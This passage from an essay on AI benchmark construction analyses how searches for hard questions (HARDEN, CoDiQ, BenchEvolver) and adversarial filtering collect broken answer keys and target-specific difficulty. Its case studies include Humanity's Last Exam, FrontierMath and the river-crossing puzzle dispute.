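One way to avoid such accidents is to allow only mechanical edits. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) changes the text of mathematics problems by fixed rules and tells the model how to reverse the changes. The correct answer stays the same, but a model may fail because it can't decode the text, which has little to do with reading a messy report.

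### One generation of HARDEN

Kumaran, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *HARDEN*, built an evolutionary search for freer rewrites that keep the answer. It looks for the rewrite x′ with the lowest score

s(x′) = share of ten sampled answers that match the original answer key

provided that x′ passes checks of correctness, realism and validity, and that s(x′) is above zero.

Before the search begins, an agent reads a sample of the questions and lists eight to eleven *complexity axes*, which are ways to make that kind of question harder. For questions about company reports, the axes included replacing a table's row labels with accounting shorthand, adding similar rows, and moving a fact into a footnote. A second agent studies real documents and writes a rubric for judging realism.

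One generation then goes as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.8 writes 11 rewrites of the current question, each along one axis.
2. For the correctness check, the same model lists the facts and task wording on which the answer depends. Three separate calls then check whether each rewrite preserves them, and at least two must agree that it does.
3. For the realism check, three more calls score each remaining rewrite against the rubric, again with a majority vote.
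4. For the validity check, ordinary code confirms that the edits touched only the permitted files and that the benchmark can still run the question.
5. The target model answers each surviving rewrite ten times.
6. The search discards any rewrite that scores zero and keeps the five lowest scorers. If scores tie, it prefers the rewrite with more varied answers, as measured by semantic entropy. The best one becomes the starting point for the next generation.

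The search chooses axes based on past results. An axis that has been tried gets a priority of 4I/A + G/A, where A is the number of times the search has tried it, G is the number of its rewrites that passed the checks, and I is the number of those that lowered the score. With A = 4, G = 3 and I = 2, the priority is 2.75, compared with 1.5 for an untried axis. Kumaran and colleagues also added fixed bonuses. For company reports, the shorthand axis got 5 extra points, the most the formula itself can give, so both human choices and past results guided this search.

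After four generations and up to 44 rewrites, the search returns the best rewrite if it scores below the original. In one case, the model had to decide whether a confidentiality agreement required some information to be returned when the agreement ended. The correct label was that the agreement didn't mention this. The rewrite added a formal preamble and addresses for notices but left the operative clauses unchanged, and the largest target model's score fell from 10 out of 10 to 3.

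The search excludes rewrites that score zero because a zero suggests that the rewrite has destroyed the task, but this test is crude. Suppose a model misreads the unfair bakery question one time in ten and gives the old answer. It has a 65% chance of doing so at least once in ten tries, so the faulty rewrite usually survives. A fair rewrite that the model gets right only 5% of the time has a 60% chance of scoring zero and being discarded.

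### Accuracy before and after

Kumaran and colleagues took 200 questions from each of three benchmarks. FinQA questions require calculations from company reports, PubMedQA questions require a yes, no or maybe answer based on the abstract of a medical paper, and ContractNLI questions require deciding whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. The search targeted three sizes of Qwen3.5, with 35, 122 and 397 billion parameters. The table gives percentage accuracy on the original questions and after the search.

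| Benchmark | 35 billion | 122 billion | 397 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FinQA | 71.6 → 49.4 | 72.4 → 59.6 | 73.8 → 60.5 |
| PubMedQA | 76.1 → 50.4 | 77.7 → 33.5 | 76.8 → 37.9 |
| ContractNLI | 70.5 → 53.8 | 72.9 → 54.3 | 71.4 → 60.0 |

The average loss was 22.7 percentage points, and it was about the same for the biggest model (21.2) as for the smallest (21.5). The abstract presents the 22.7-point figure as a comparison with single-pass rewriting, but the results show that it is the loss relative to the original questions.

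In single-pass rewriting, Claude saw five difficult examples and then wrote one harder version of each question, which had to pass the same correctness and realism checks. On average, accuracy fell by 1.4 points on FinQA and 0.3 on ContractNLI, and rose by 3.9 on PubMedQA. Letting Claude search the web made little difference except on PubMedQA, where accuracy rose by 5.6 points. Most of these rewrites just lengthened or paraphrased the text, for example by expanding "15 degrees head-down tilt" into a fuller description of the same position. The largest gap between the two methods was 49.9 points, on PubMedQA with the middle-sized model.

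This comparison gives evolution up to 44 attempts and the alternative only one. It shows that feedback and repetition together work better than a single attempt, but generating 44 independent rewrites and keeping the hardest might work nearly as well as evolution.

A method that makes more attempts is also more likely to find a low score by luck. Suppose a model gets a question right 70% of the time and none of its 44 rewrites is harder. If the model answers each rewrite ten times, the lowest of the 44 scores will average about 37%. Kumaran and colleagues do not describe scoring the selected rewrites again on fresh answers, so luck probably explains some of the reported drop in accuracy.

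Luck can't explain most of the loss on PubMedQA. With the middle-sized model, the search lowered the score on 142 of the 200 questions, and average accuracy on those fell from 92.1% to 29.9%. By the same calculation, luck alone would lower the score on a question with a true accuracy of 92% to about 69%. Either these rewrites are much harder for the model, or many of them have changed the right answer.

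### Whether the answers still held

To test the correctness check, Kumaran and colleagues recruited people online who said they worked in finance or healthcare. Participants saw an original question and its rewrite, with the changes highlighted, and judged whether the old answer was still correct. Half of the 40 pairs came from FinQA and half from PubMedQA, and the automatic check had accepted 20 of the rewrites and rejected the other 20. Three people judged each pair, and the majority accepted 39 of the 40 rewrites, including 19 of the 20 that the check had rejected.

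If the participants were right, the check is far too strict and the search discarded good rewrites, but the rewrites it kept are sound. If the participants overlooked errors, their approval of all 20 accepted rewrites is weak evidence that those rewrites are sound, because they approved almost everything. Nobody independently tested their expertise, and the study doesn't establish which explanation is correct. It is therefore unknown how many of the rewrites behind the accuracy losses have a wrong answer key.

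A second study used 25 FinQA pairs, most of them with rewrites meant to make the original answer wrong. The co-authors who judged the pairs agreed on 21, and the check matched their verdict on 18. It caught all ten faulty rewrites that a language model had produced on request, but passed two of the seven made by hand. One shifted a time period in a financial table, much like the unfair bakery question, and the other changed a location but left the numbers unchanged. All three calls to the model gave the same verdict in both cases, so repeating the check didn't help.

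The numbers are tiny, but subtle errors of this kind matter most because a search for low scores tends to collect faulty rewrites that pass the check. There was no such study for PubMedQA, where accuracy fell furthest and where a few added qualifications could change the reasonable answer from "yes" to "maybe". I therefore consider the PubMedQA losses the least secure of the three.

The evidence on realism is also mixed. On FinQA, participants called 60% of cases realistic both for the real cases and for those written by GPT-3.5, an old and weak model. The automatic check accepted 90% of the real cases and none of GPT-3.5's. On PubMedQA, the check and the participants agreed on 85% of cases, but the check accepted 90% of GPT-3.5's cases and the participants only 60%.

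All three target models belong to one family, and Kumaran and colleagues did not test whether a rewrite that is hard for one model is also hard for another. They also switched off the models' reasoning mode, although the models could still write out steps before answering. Reasoning did not consistently help in a small pilot, but the pilot used only original questions, so models that reason at length might still answer many of the rewrites correctly.

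### CoDiQ's escalating questions

A search that doesn't have to keep the original answer can change the problem itself. *CoDiQ* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn a simple mathematics or programming question into a competition problem, and then to make the result harder, for up to eight rounds.

The prompt lists six strategies. The model can enlarge the data until simple methods are too slow, recast the problem in abstract mathematics, add conditions that a solver must keep track of, hide a known theorem behind a story, or add awkward special cases. It can also reverse the problem. For example, finding the shortest path through a network becomes finding a network whose shortest path has a given length.

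CoDiQ estimates difficulty in two ways, without running a panel of target models. One language model ranks the questions by how hard they look, and a small network predicts from Qwen3-8B's internal activity whether that model will answer correctly. Another model, Qwen3-32B, judges whether the question is solvable. CoDiQ stops rewriting a question when its estimated difficulty falls or it appears unsolvable, and discards the last version. CoDiQ never establishes a correct answer, so "solvable" means only that Qwen3-32B found nothing missing, unclear or contradictory.

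In one example, the original question is how many ways there are to pick numbers from a list so that their sum is odd. Each round adds conditions on the remainders of the sum and of how many numbers are picked. A program can find the answer by going through the list once and keeping a running count for every combination of remainders.

| Version | Conditions | Combinations to track |
| --- | --- | --- |
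| Original | The sum is odd | 2 |
| Round 1 | Also, the sum leaves 1 when divided by 3, and an even number are picked | 12 |
| Round 2 | Also, the sum leaves 2 when divided by 5, and the number picked leaves 2 when divided by 4 | 120 |
| Round 3 | Also, conditions on dividing the sum by 7 and 11, and the number picked leaves 2 when divided by 8 | 18,480 |

CoDiQ rejected the last version as unsolvable. Peng and colleagues say that a list of 100,000 numbers would take about 1.8 billion steps, and that short lists usually contain no selection that meets all the conditions. But "unsolvable" here means something closer to "impractical", because the question has a definite answer for every list and the same program finds it. If the remainders are spread evenly, even a list of 100 numbers has about 7 × 10²⁵ valid selections. The later versions also require more bookkeeping but no new idea.

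CoDiQ also attributed 43% of about 39,000 failed rounds to missing information or contradictory conditions in the questions. Three experts with doctorates examined 200 accepted and rejected questions, found 82% of the accepted ones valid, and agreed with 90% of the rejections. The other rejected questions were sound but too hard for Qwen3-32B to recognise as such. The checking model's ability therefore limits how hard the accepted questions can be, which Peng and colleagues call the "Verifier Paradox".

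An error rate of 18% is very high for a test. If a model failed 30% of the accepted questions, faulty questions could account for more than half of its failures. Such errors may matter less in training. A small model trained on progressively harder CoDiQ questions scored 70.6% on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 64.3% after training on the original questions.

### Checking a written solution

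A checker has more to examine when a new problem must come with a worked solution. *Code2Math* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent runs small computer experiments, looks for a pattern and writes a new mathematics problem with its solution. A second agent rejects the problem if it finds a flaw in any step. A third judges whether the key insight has become harder to discover.

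GPT-5.2, acting as an outside judge, agreed that 74 of the 90 accepted problems from the worst of five problem-writing models were solvable, as were all 98 from the best. But high agreement between language models can be misleading. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) found that a panel of models flagged 1.7% of the items in a grammar test, while native speakers did not support the intended answer for 5.5%.

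Test results did not always match the third agent's judgment of difficulty. GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort solved 70% of the original problems and 70% of the versions written by DeepSeek-Chat, but only 61% of the versions written by Gemini 3 Pro.

### Starting from the solution

Programming problems allow a stronger check, because a computer can run the solution. *BenchEvolver* (2026) changes the solution first and then writes a problem to fit it. One original problem gives a list of numbers and an allowed range for each position. The task is to count the lists that stay within the ranges and have the same differences between neighbours as the given list. Any such list is the given list with one number d added to every entry. Each range limits d to an interval, so the answer is the number of whole numbers that lie in all the intervals.

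The new version replaces differences with XOR, an operation that compares two numbers in binary and writes 1 wherever their digits differ. The allowed values no longer form an interval. If x XOR 2 must lie between 1 and 2, for example, x can be 0 or 3 but not 1 or 2. The old program fails, so the solver needs a method that works digit by digit.

The system then compares answers from three sources: the new solution, a slow but simple program written from the problem statement alone, and a language model that works out the sample answers from the same statement. If the answers disagree, the system tries up to three times to repair the problem before rejecting it. Once the answers agree, each target model tries the problem four times, and the system keeps the problem only if the models do worse than they did on the original.

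With GPT-5.4-mini writing the problems, Claude Opus 4.7 judged 97.7% of the accepted ones valid, compared with 79.3% when the statement came first. Competitive programmers who didn't know which problems were new rated the new ones harder than the originals (3.21 against 1.83 on a five-point scale) and slightly clearer. These ratings are better evidence than CoDiQ has that the difficulty doesn't come from confusing wording.

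The hardest set began with 43 problems, on which eight models had an average success rate of 87.0%. Their average fell to 45.7% on the 55 new problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote the new problems, dropped from 96.5% to 56.8%. A model can fail its own problem because it had the solution when it wrote the statement, but must later find that solution from the statement alone.

For the final benchmark, people reviewed each new problem, and the team kept only those with a solve rate between 5% and 75% across the eight models. The lower limit has the same purpose as HARDEN's exclusion of zeros and the same drawback, since it also removes sound problems that no tested model could solve.

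The three-way comparison doesn't work for scientific programming, where a slow but simple program is rarely available. Instead, the system asks a model to solve the problem from the statement alone, and the best of three attempts must pass at least half the tests. This can reveal that the statement omits something, but if the model that wrote the solution misunderstands the science, its new attempts may repeat the mistake and pass.

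## Telling hard items from broken ones

Every check on rewritten questions misses some faulty ones. A search for failures then collects them, because a wrong answer key can make even a perfect model fail every time. How much these questions distort the results depends on how capable the tested model is and how carefully the questions were written.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a searcher has 1,000 candidate items, 30 of which are broken and always marked wrong. A target that solves 95% of the 970 sound items fails about 49 of them, so broken items make up 30 of its 79 failures, or 38%. A target that solves 99% of the sound items fails only about 10 of them, so broken items make up 76% of its failures.

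| Sound items solved | Sound items failed | Broken items failed | Broken share of failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 291 | 30 | 9% |
| 95% | 49 | 30 | 38% |
| 99% | 10 | 30 | 76% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 30 | 97% |

If b is the share of items that are broken and e is the target's error rate on sound items, then

broken share of failures = b / (b + (1 − b)e)

The share of recorded failures caused by broken items reaches one half when e = b/(1 − b), which is close to b when b is small. So once a model makes mistakes about as rarely as the people who wrote the test, about half of its recorded failures come from errors in the test.

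As the target improves, a search has to go through more candidates to find the same number of real failures. If 3% of candidates are broken, finding 100 real failures takes about 2,060 candidates, including about 62 broken ones, when the target is 95% accurate. At 99% accuracy, it takes about 10,300 candidates, including about 309 broken ones.

Asking each failed question again raises the share of broken items among the failures. Suppose half of the 95% target's failures on sound items are one-off slips and half are on questions it always fails. Retesting removes the slips and leaves about 24 sound items alongside all 30 broken ones, so the broken share rises from 38% to 55%.

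Checking items lowers the broken share, but the share rises again as targets improve. A check that removes nine in ten broken items and no sound ones cuts the broken share from 76% to 24% for a target that solves 99%. With the same check, the share is 76% for a target that solves 99.9%.

Models are already in this range on some tests. The best models score about 97% on Humanity's First Exam, the benchmark by Kelly and colleagues, so they fail about 16 of its 544 prompts. Five faulty prompts would account for nearly a third of those failures. People can at least check such elementary prompts quickly, which isn't true of research-level questions.

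Dropping easy items raises the share of broken ones, just as searching for hard items does. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, uses a "hard subset" of CritPt v2, a set of 70 research-level physics questions. It left out the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. A question with a wrong answer key would rarely be among those 30. If three of the 70 were broken, they would now be three of 40. GPT-6 Astra, which scored 72%, fails only about 11 of the 40, so broken questions could account for over a quarter of its failures. The CritPt team had revised the questions before the easy ones were dropped, which is the right order.

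### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-documented case is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, 41% of them in mathematics. Its makers accepted only questions that the leading models of the time had failed. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, count more than 70,000 attempts to write such a question, of which about 13,000 went on to human reviewers. If 3% of the attempts had used a faulty question that always defeated the models, faulty questions would have made up 16% of those 13,000. (The real sum is messier, because contributors could revise a question and try again.)

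The organisers did not expect reviewers to verify each solution in full. FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for scientific research, later audited the biology and chemistry questions using human review and AI analysis. It concluded that about 29% had answers that were wrong or misleading according to published literature, as The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

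The makers had also run their own audits. They recruited students from leading American universities to solve 200 questions in full, identified types of question that were often faulty, such as those relying on rounded numbers, and removed or revised similar ones. From a second sample of 200, they made a final estimate that experts disagree with the official answer on 15.4% of the public set. With a sample that small, the true figure could easily be five points higher or lower. After release, the makers paid people to report errors. They also removed questions that a web search could easily answer, and according to Scale Labs, some of the replacements came from a backup pool.

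A further review of the biology, chemistry and health questions put the disagreement rate at about 18%. The rate rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI describe that method and its result as close to FutureHouse's. Much of the dispute is therefore about how to count disagreements. The makers argue for several reviewers per question because, in some cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer the others could not verify.

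That is a good argument. Their second argument, that some answers come from a contributor's own experiments and can't be found in the literature, is a weaker defence. If nobody else can confirm an answer, we can learn little about a model from its failure to give it. Question authors also helped settle the disagreements that the 200-question audits raised, and they had an interest in keeping their questions.

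An expert's disagreement doesn't prove that an answer key is wrong. But if models were marked wrong on all of the disputed 15.4% of questions whatever they answered, none could score much above 85%. GPT-5 scored 25.3%, so disputed questions could account for at most about a fifth of its failures. For a model that scored 75%, they could account for up to 62%. A low score on the exam was thus fairly safe evidence that a model lacked something, but the questions a high-scoring model still misses are much weaker evidence of this.

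The makers announced a regularly corrected version, HLE-Rolling, for when models reach this ceiling. The same two organisations have also produced HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest on it with 68%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 64%. Both scored 78% on the reasoning half, but Claude Opus 5.5 scored only 58% on the knowledge half and GPT-6 Astra only 50%.

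These scores limit how many items can be hopelessly broken. At most 22% of the reasoning questions and 42% of the knowledge questions can be impossible for Opus 5.5 to pass, and the real numbers are presumably far lower. The gap between the halves may mean that the models lack obscure facts, or that more faulty keys survived among the knowledge questions, where there is often nothing to calculate. The scores can't separate these explanations because, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, each model gets one attempt per question and a language model does the grading. Repeated attempts would at least show which failures were slips, and an error rate for the refined set would be even more useful.

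### Six pairs in a boat for three

Puzzles that a program generates and grades seem to avoid arguments about answer keys. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on four such puzzles. In one, N actors and their N agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. A simulator checked each move a model proposed. Accuracy fell to zero as the puzzles grew, which Shojaee and colleagues took as a sign of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

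In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen, who credited Claude Opus as co-author, replied that the river crossings with six or more pairs had no solution because the boat held only three people. Lawsen later described the reply as a joke that contained errors, but it was right about this.

On any bank with an agent, actors can't outnumber agents. When there are agents on both banks, each bank must have exactly as many actors as agents. A boat for three can keep that balance only by moving one pair at a time, and then a pair has to bring the boat back. The first boatload of agents puts at most three pairs on the far bank. The return trip reduces this to two, and the number then alternates between two and three. To finish, one boatload must carry all the remaining agents. With at most two agents already across and room for only three in the boat, six pairs can never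 cross.

A simulator that checks moves can't detect that a puzzle is impossible. It rejects every wrong solution, but it gives a model the same zero for failing an impossible puzzle as for failing a solvable one. A model that correctly replied that there was no solution would also have scored zero. A computer could have checked for a solution in an instant, because twelve people and a boat can be arranged on two banks in only 2¹³ = 8,192 ways.

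The impossible puzzles were only part of the evidence for Apple's conclusion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle (moving a stack of discs between pegs) that takes 31 moves, but it failed the river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves and has a well-known solution. Accuracy also collapsed on the other three puzzles, where every instance had a solution. Lawsen replied that limits on the length of the models' output caused the Hanoi failures.

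*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, repeated two of the experiments. When given only solvable river crossings, the models solved some with more than 100 pairs. They still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, which require at least 255 moves, and output limits explained only part of the difficulty.

The success with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds. By the argument above, a crossing that size needs a boat that holds at least four people, which makes the solution trivial: two pairs cross, one pair returns, and this repeats until everyone is across. A small crossing with a boat barely big enough is harder than a huge one with a boat that has room to spare. The original experiment's results for six or more pairs provide no evidence about the models, but the failure with three pairs was a real failure of the models tested.

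### What each check can miss

Computing the answer with a program or solver prevents calculation errors, but it doesn't guarantee that the program and the question describe the same problem. For example, a program that counts the ways five people can sit at a round table returns 120 if it lists every assignment of people to chairs, 24 if it treats rotations as the same seating, and 12 if it also treats mirror images as the same. Each count is correct for one reading of the question, and a model that chooses a different reading from the program's fails every time.

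FrontierMath shows how often the answer key can be wrong under automatic grading. Models submit a short Python function, and a program checks whether its output matches the stored answer, but this check can't correct a stored answer that is wrong. Epoch AI once reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of problems. In the June 2026 update, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total, according to the change log in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

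A proof checker is stricter, since it accepts a formal proof only if every step follows. The weak point is then the translation into formal language. In Lean, a widely used proof language, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. This makes the obvious-looking statement "a − b + b = a for all natural numbers" false, because 3 − 5 + 5 = 5. If a test asked for a proof of it, every model would fail. Unlike other methods, formal proof lets a model show that such an item is broken by proving the statement false. But few questions in medicine or history can be put into Lean.

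For those subjects, a question writer can tie the answer to a source document. This makes disputes easier to settle and stops a language model from inventing the answer. The document may still be out of date, or other documents may contradict it, as FutureHouse found in biology and chemistry. The question may also make sense only to someone who has the document open.

Independent experts can notice all of these faults if they have the time. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. Reading a proposed solution and finding it plausible is much easier than solving the problem without seeing the answer. The difference between 1 in 20 and 42% suggests how much a reviewer who only reads the solution can miss, though the later audit also had help from much stronger models.

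As models improve, they make fewer real errors, so faulty answer keys account for a larger share of their apparent failures. But their disagreement with a key also becomes better evidence that the key is wrong. If nine out of ten attempts at a problem give 24 and the key gives 120, the key is worth checking. If all ten attempts give different numbers, the problem is more likely to be too hard for the model.

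Models can also agree because they share a mistake, as when the panel of models passed most of the faulty grammar items, which native speakers rejected. They may also agree with an answer key for bad reasons. In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on surface features such as single words and word pairs. On several of 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, these classifiers could predict the keyed answers well above chance. The paper also reports inconclusive evidence that some language models rely on similar cues. Such models could agree with a wrong key that follows the usual pattern of wording, which would make the key look correct.

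If an evaluator changes the answer key whenever the models agree on a different answer, the test can't reveal errors that all the models share. It is safer to check the disputed answer by calculation or expert review. However, reviewing only the items a model failed still biases its score upward, because every correction in its favour raises the score, while faulty items that it passed go unexamined.

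### Discarding what no model solves

The easiest remedy is to discard any item that no model gets right. HARDEN does this by excluding rewrites that score zero, and BenchEvolver does it by setting a lower limit on the solve rate. In the example with 1,000 candidates, this rule would remove all 30 broken items with no extra work.

Now suppose that 10 of the 49 sound items that the 95% target fails are beyond every current model, and that each of the other 39 has been solved at least once by some model. The rule removes 40 items, the 30 broken ones and the 10 that no current model can solve. The remaining items can show that one model fails where another succeeds, or that a model is unreliable, but they can't show that anything is beyond all current models, because each has been solved by at least one of them.

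Deleting the problems that AI systems failed would have removed most of FrontierMath's Tier 4, where the best score at launch was about 5%. Some of the deleted problems would have been broken, since a later audit corrected 12 of the original 50 and removed 7. But the others were sound and hard, and AI systems have since solved them all.

The rule also misses broken items when a random guess can easily match the answer key. Suppose a multiple-choice question has five options and the key marks a wrong one as correct. If eight weak models each guess four times at random, the chance that at least one of the 32 guesses matches the key is 99.9%, and the item stays in. Strong models would rarely choose that option, so the item would look hard for the best models in particular.

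It makes more sense to set the unsolved items aside and check them thoroughly. In the example, that means checking 40 items instead of 1,000, few enough for specialists to solve each one from scratch. The items that pass this check are the most valuable in the collection.

### Why optimisation has less of this trouble

An evaluator testing a routing or packing algorithm usually doesn't need an answer key. Producing the 9.2 km route and adding up the distances is enough to prove that the courier's 15.1 km route was bad. The 9.2 km route doesn't have to be the shortest possible, because a shorter one would only make the algorithm's result look worse.

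Often a solution can be proved optimal. In the bin-packing family, the items fill two bins exactly, so no packing can use fewer. Programs that solve large routing problems use the same principle, shortening the best tour found while raising a lower bound on the length of any tour. When the tour's length equals the bound, the tour is optimal.

If the best known tour is longer than the lower bound, the gap between them limits the uncertainty about the shortest possible tour. With a best known tour of 1,000 km and a lower bound of 980 km, an algorithm's tour of 1,100 km is between 10% and 12.2% too long. A history question whose answer key may be wrong has no comparable range.

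For problems with a yes-or-no answer, one answer can be harder to verify than the other. A single assignment that works proves that a logical formula is satisfiable, and anybody can check it. Proving that no assignment works can take a very long argument, although many solvers can write out their proofs for a separate program to verify.

None of this protects against a faulty instance. A solver would have certified the shortest route even on the courier's map with the impossible 1,000 km road.

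## Whether difficulty carries over to other models and metrics

Even a question with a correct answer key can look harder in a search than it is. The difficulty a search records is roughly a sum:

measured difficulty = difficulty shared by most models + extra difficulty for the target + bias of the metric + luck

An instance's measured difficulty is the sum of four terms: difficulty shared across models, difficulty peculiar to the target model, bias in the metric, and luck. A search that keeps the instances with the highest totals favours those on which all four are high, but only the shared difficulty carries over to other models and metrics. Retesting on new samples removes the luck. Testing other models shows how much of the difficulty is peculiar to the target, and using a second metric can reveal bias in the first.

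### Luck and fresh questions

Suppose a model has a true error rate of exactly 10% on each of 1,000 topics, and an evaluator tests it on 20 questions per topic. The model fails two questions per topic on average, but there is a 91% chance that it fails at least seven on at least one topic. The most likely measured error rate on the worst topic is 35%, or seven failures, and the ten worst topics average about 31%. An evaluator who reported those ten topics as weaknesses would be wrong, because the model's true error rate is the same on every topic.

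If the evaluator writes 20 new questions on the worst topic, the model will fail about two of them, an effect called *regression to the mean*. The estimate should use only the new questions, because pooling them with the original 20 would give about 9 failures in 40, or 22.5%, more than twice the true rate of 10%.

When topics really do differ, part of a high score survives retesting. Let m be the average error rate over all topics, and let r be the share of the variation in observed rates that comes from real differences between topics. Then, approximately,

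expected true rate = m + r × (observed rate − m)

If the true rates average 10% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, r is about 0.36 with 20 questions per topic. A topic with an observed rate of 40% then has an expected true rate of about 21%. With 200 questions per topic, r is about 0.85 and the expected true rate is about 36%.

The search for hard translation topics by Xu and colleagues shows how quickly retesting can correct overestimates of difficulty. One version of their search sampled every topic once and then repeatedly sampled the topic with the highest average score. After 3,000 samples, when this resampling had barely begun, the ten topics that looked hardest had an average score of 40.1 but a true average of only 15.1. After another 1,000 samples, the ten that looked hardest had an average score of 22.6 and a true average of 22.1.

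Before the retesting began, the ten leading topics scored 20.6 points too high after 1,000 samples and 25.0 points too high after 3,000. The error grew because more searching gave more topics a chance to look bad by accident.

### Filtering with 18 different models

Fresh questions don't show whether a topic or example is hard for models other than the target. Jason Phang and colleagues tested this in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They used each of 18 language models in turn, from very small ones to some of the best at the time, as the *adversary* in AFLite, which filters out easy examples. They filtered only the test data, so AFLite's simple classifiers learned from training examples and then picked out the easy test examples.

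They then ran all 18 models on each filtered test set. The four tasks were SNLI, the sentence-pair dataset described earlier; MNLI, a similar dataset; and Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, two multiple-choice tests of common sense.

Much of the difficulty carried over to other models. Most models scored lower when the adversary used for filtering was stronger. On MNLI, where guessing would give about 33%, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. Scores on the two commonsense tasks fell less.

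The ranking of the models was less stable and changed from one adversary to the next. On MNLI and SNLI, strong adversaries distorted it badly, partly because they left the scores close together, between 35% and 45%. If 18 models were spread evenly over that range, neighbouring scores would be about 0.6 points apart. On a test of 1,000 questions, each score would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance alone would change the ranking.

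When Phang and colleagues tested each model on a set that the same pretrained model had filtered, almost every model fell several places in the ranking and none rose. Crowding can't explain this, because random reshuffling would have moved some models up.

The same penalty seems to appear in tests that people write to fool a particular model. In the last two rounds of one such test, ANLI, the writers targeted RoBERTa-Large. Most models scored at chance on these rounds, but RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below it. A model that finds every question too hard and guesses should still get about a third right, so a lower score suggests that the writers had collected RoBERTa-Large's particular mistakes. The evidence is limited, because only two of the 18 models had served as targets for such tests.

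Filtering also favoured MNLI and SNLI examples on which annotators disagreed, especially when the adversary was stronger. Five people had labelled each example, and the majority label counted as correct. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

Whatever the cause, a single correct label is a poor standard for such examples. Suppose 60% of people would choose one label and 40% another. If five annotators vote, the less popular label wins 32% of the time, so a model that always gives the more popular answer would be marked wrong on almost a third of these examples. If 90% of people agreed, the figure would be below 1%. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for contentious examples and testing whether models can predict how people's answers divide.

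### How Humanity's Last Exam was filtered

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a larger and more recent example of filtering against particular models. Before a contributor submitted a question, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 tried to answer it, and o1-mini and o1-preview also tried the text-only questions. A question with an exact answer qualified only if every model failed, but a multiple-choice question could still qualify if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess.

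| Model | Part of the filter | Score at launch (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | yes | 2.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 4.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | yes | 4.6 |
| o1 | yes | 8.0 |
| Grok 2 | no | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | no | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | no | 8.5 (text only) |
| o3-mini (high) | no | 13.4 (text only) |

The filter guaranteed low scores for the first four models, however able they were. The scores are above zero mainly because models don't always give the same answer twice, another case of regression to the mean. Phan and colleagues say the low scores are "partially by design" and warn against treating small changes near zero as progress.

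The scores of the other four models are more informative. Grok 2 did about as badly as GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-R1's 8.5% was close to the 7.8% that o1 scored on the text-only questions. The questions were therefore hard for other models of the time too. There is no sign of a large extra penalty for the models in the filter, though differences in ability could hide a smaller one. Using six models from three companies may have helped limit the penalty, and Phang and colleagues had suggested a varied group of adversaries for this reason.

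o3-mini's lead came mostly from mathematics and physics. It got 18.6% of the text-only mathematics questions right, compared with 7.4% for o1, but did worse than o1 on the humanities (5.2% against 8.8%).

The filter also distorted the published calibration error for GPT-4o, which was 89 percentage points. Calibration error is the typical gap between a model's stated confidence in its answers and its accuracy. A model that is right on exactly 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated on those questions, but if an evaluator keeps only the ones it got wrong, its calibration error becomes 90 points. Grok 2's error of 87 points is better evidence of overconfidence because the filter did not select questions for its mistakes, though it may share many of those mistakes with the models in the filter.

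Scores have since risen much higher. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* lists 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 25.3% for GPT-5. An online summary of Anthropic's results, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists 56.8% for Claude Mythos Preview without tools and 64.7% with tools such as web search. Artificial Analysis measured 55.5% for Claude Fable 5 in its own tests on the 2,158 text-only questions. The software company Vellum reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Fable 5.1 as 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with them.

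These figures aren't directly comparable, because the testers used different tools, graders and subsets of questions. Leaked answers may also explain part of the rise. The questions have been public since early 2025, so developers of later models could have trained on them. The exam's makers keep a private set of questions to detect this kind of overfitting. For the runs with tools, Anthropic blocked known web pages about the exam and counted an answer as wrong if the model had found it on such a page.

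Even so, the exam's difficulty carried over much better to other models of the same period than to models released a year or more later. A claim that a set of questions is hard for AI models therefore needs a date and a list of the models tested.

### Hard translation topics for three systems

In newer work on transfer between models, Xu and colleagues took the ten hardest topics for each of their three translation systems and checked how those topics ranked for the other two. A system's own ten hardest topics rank 1 to 10, for an average of 5.5.

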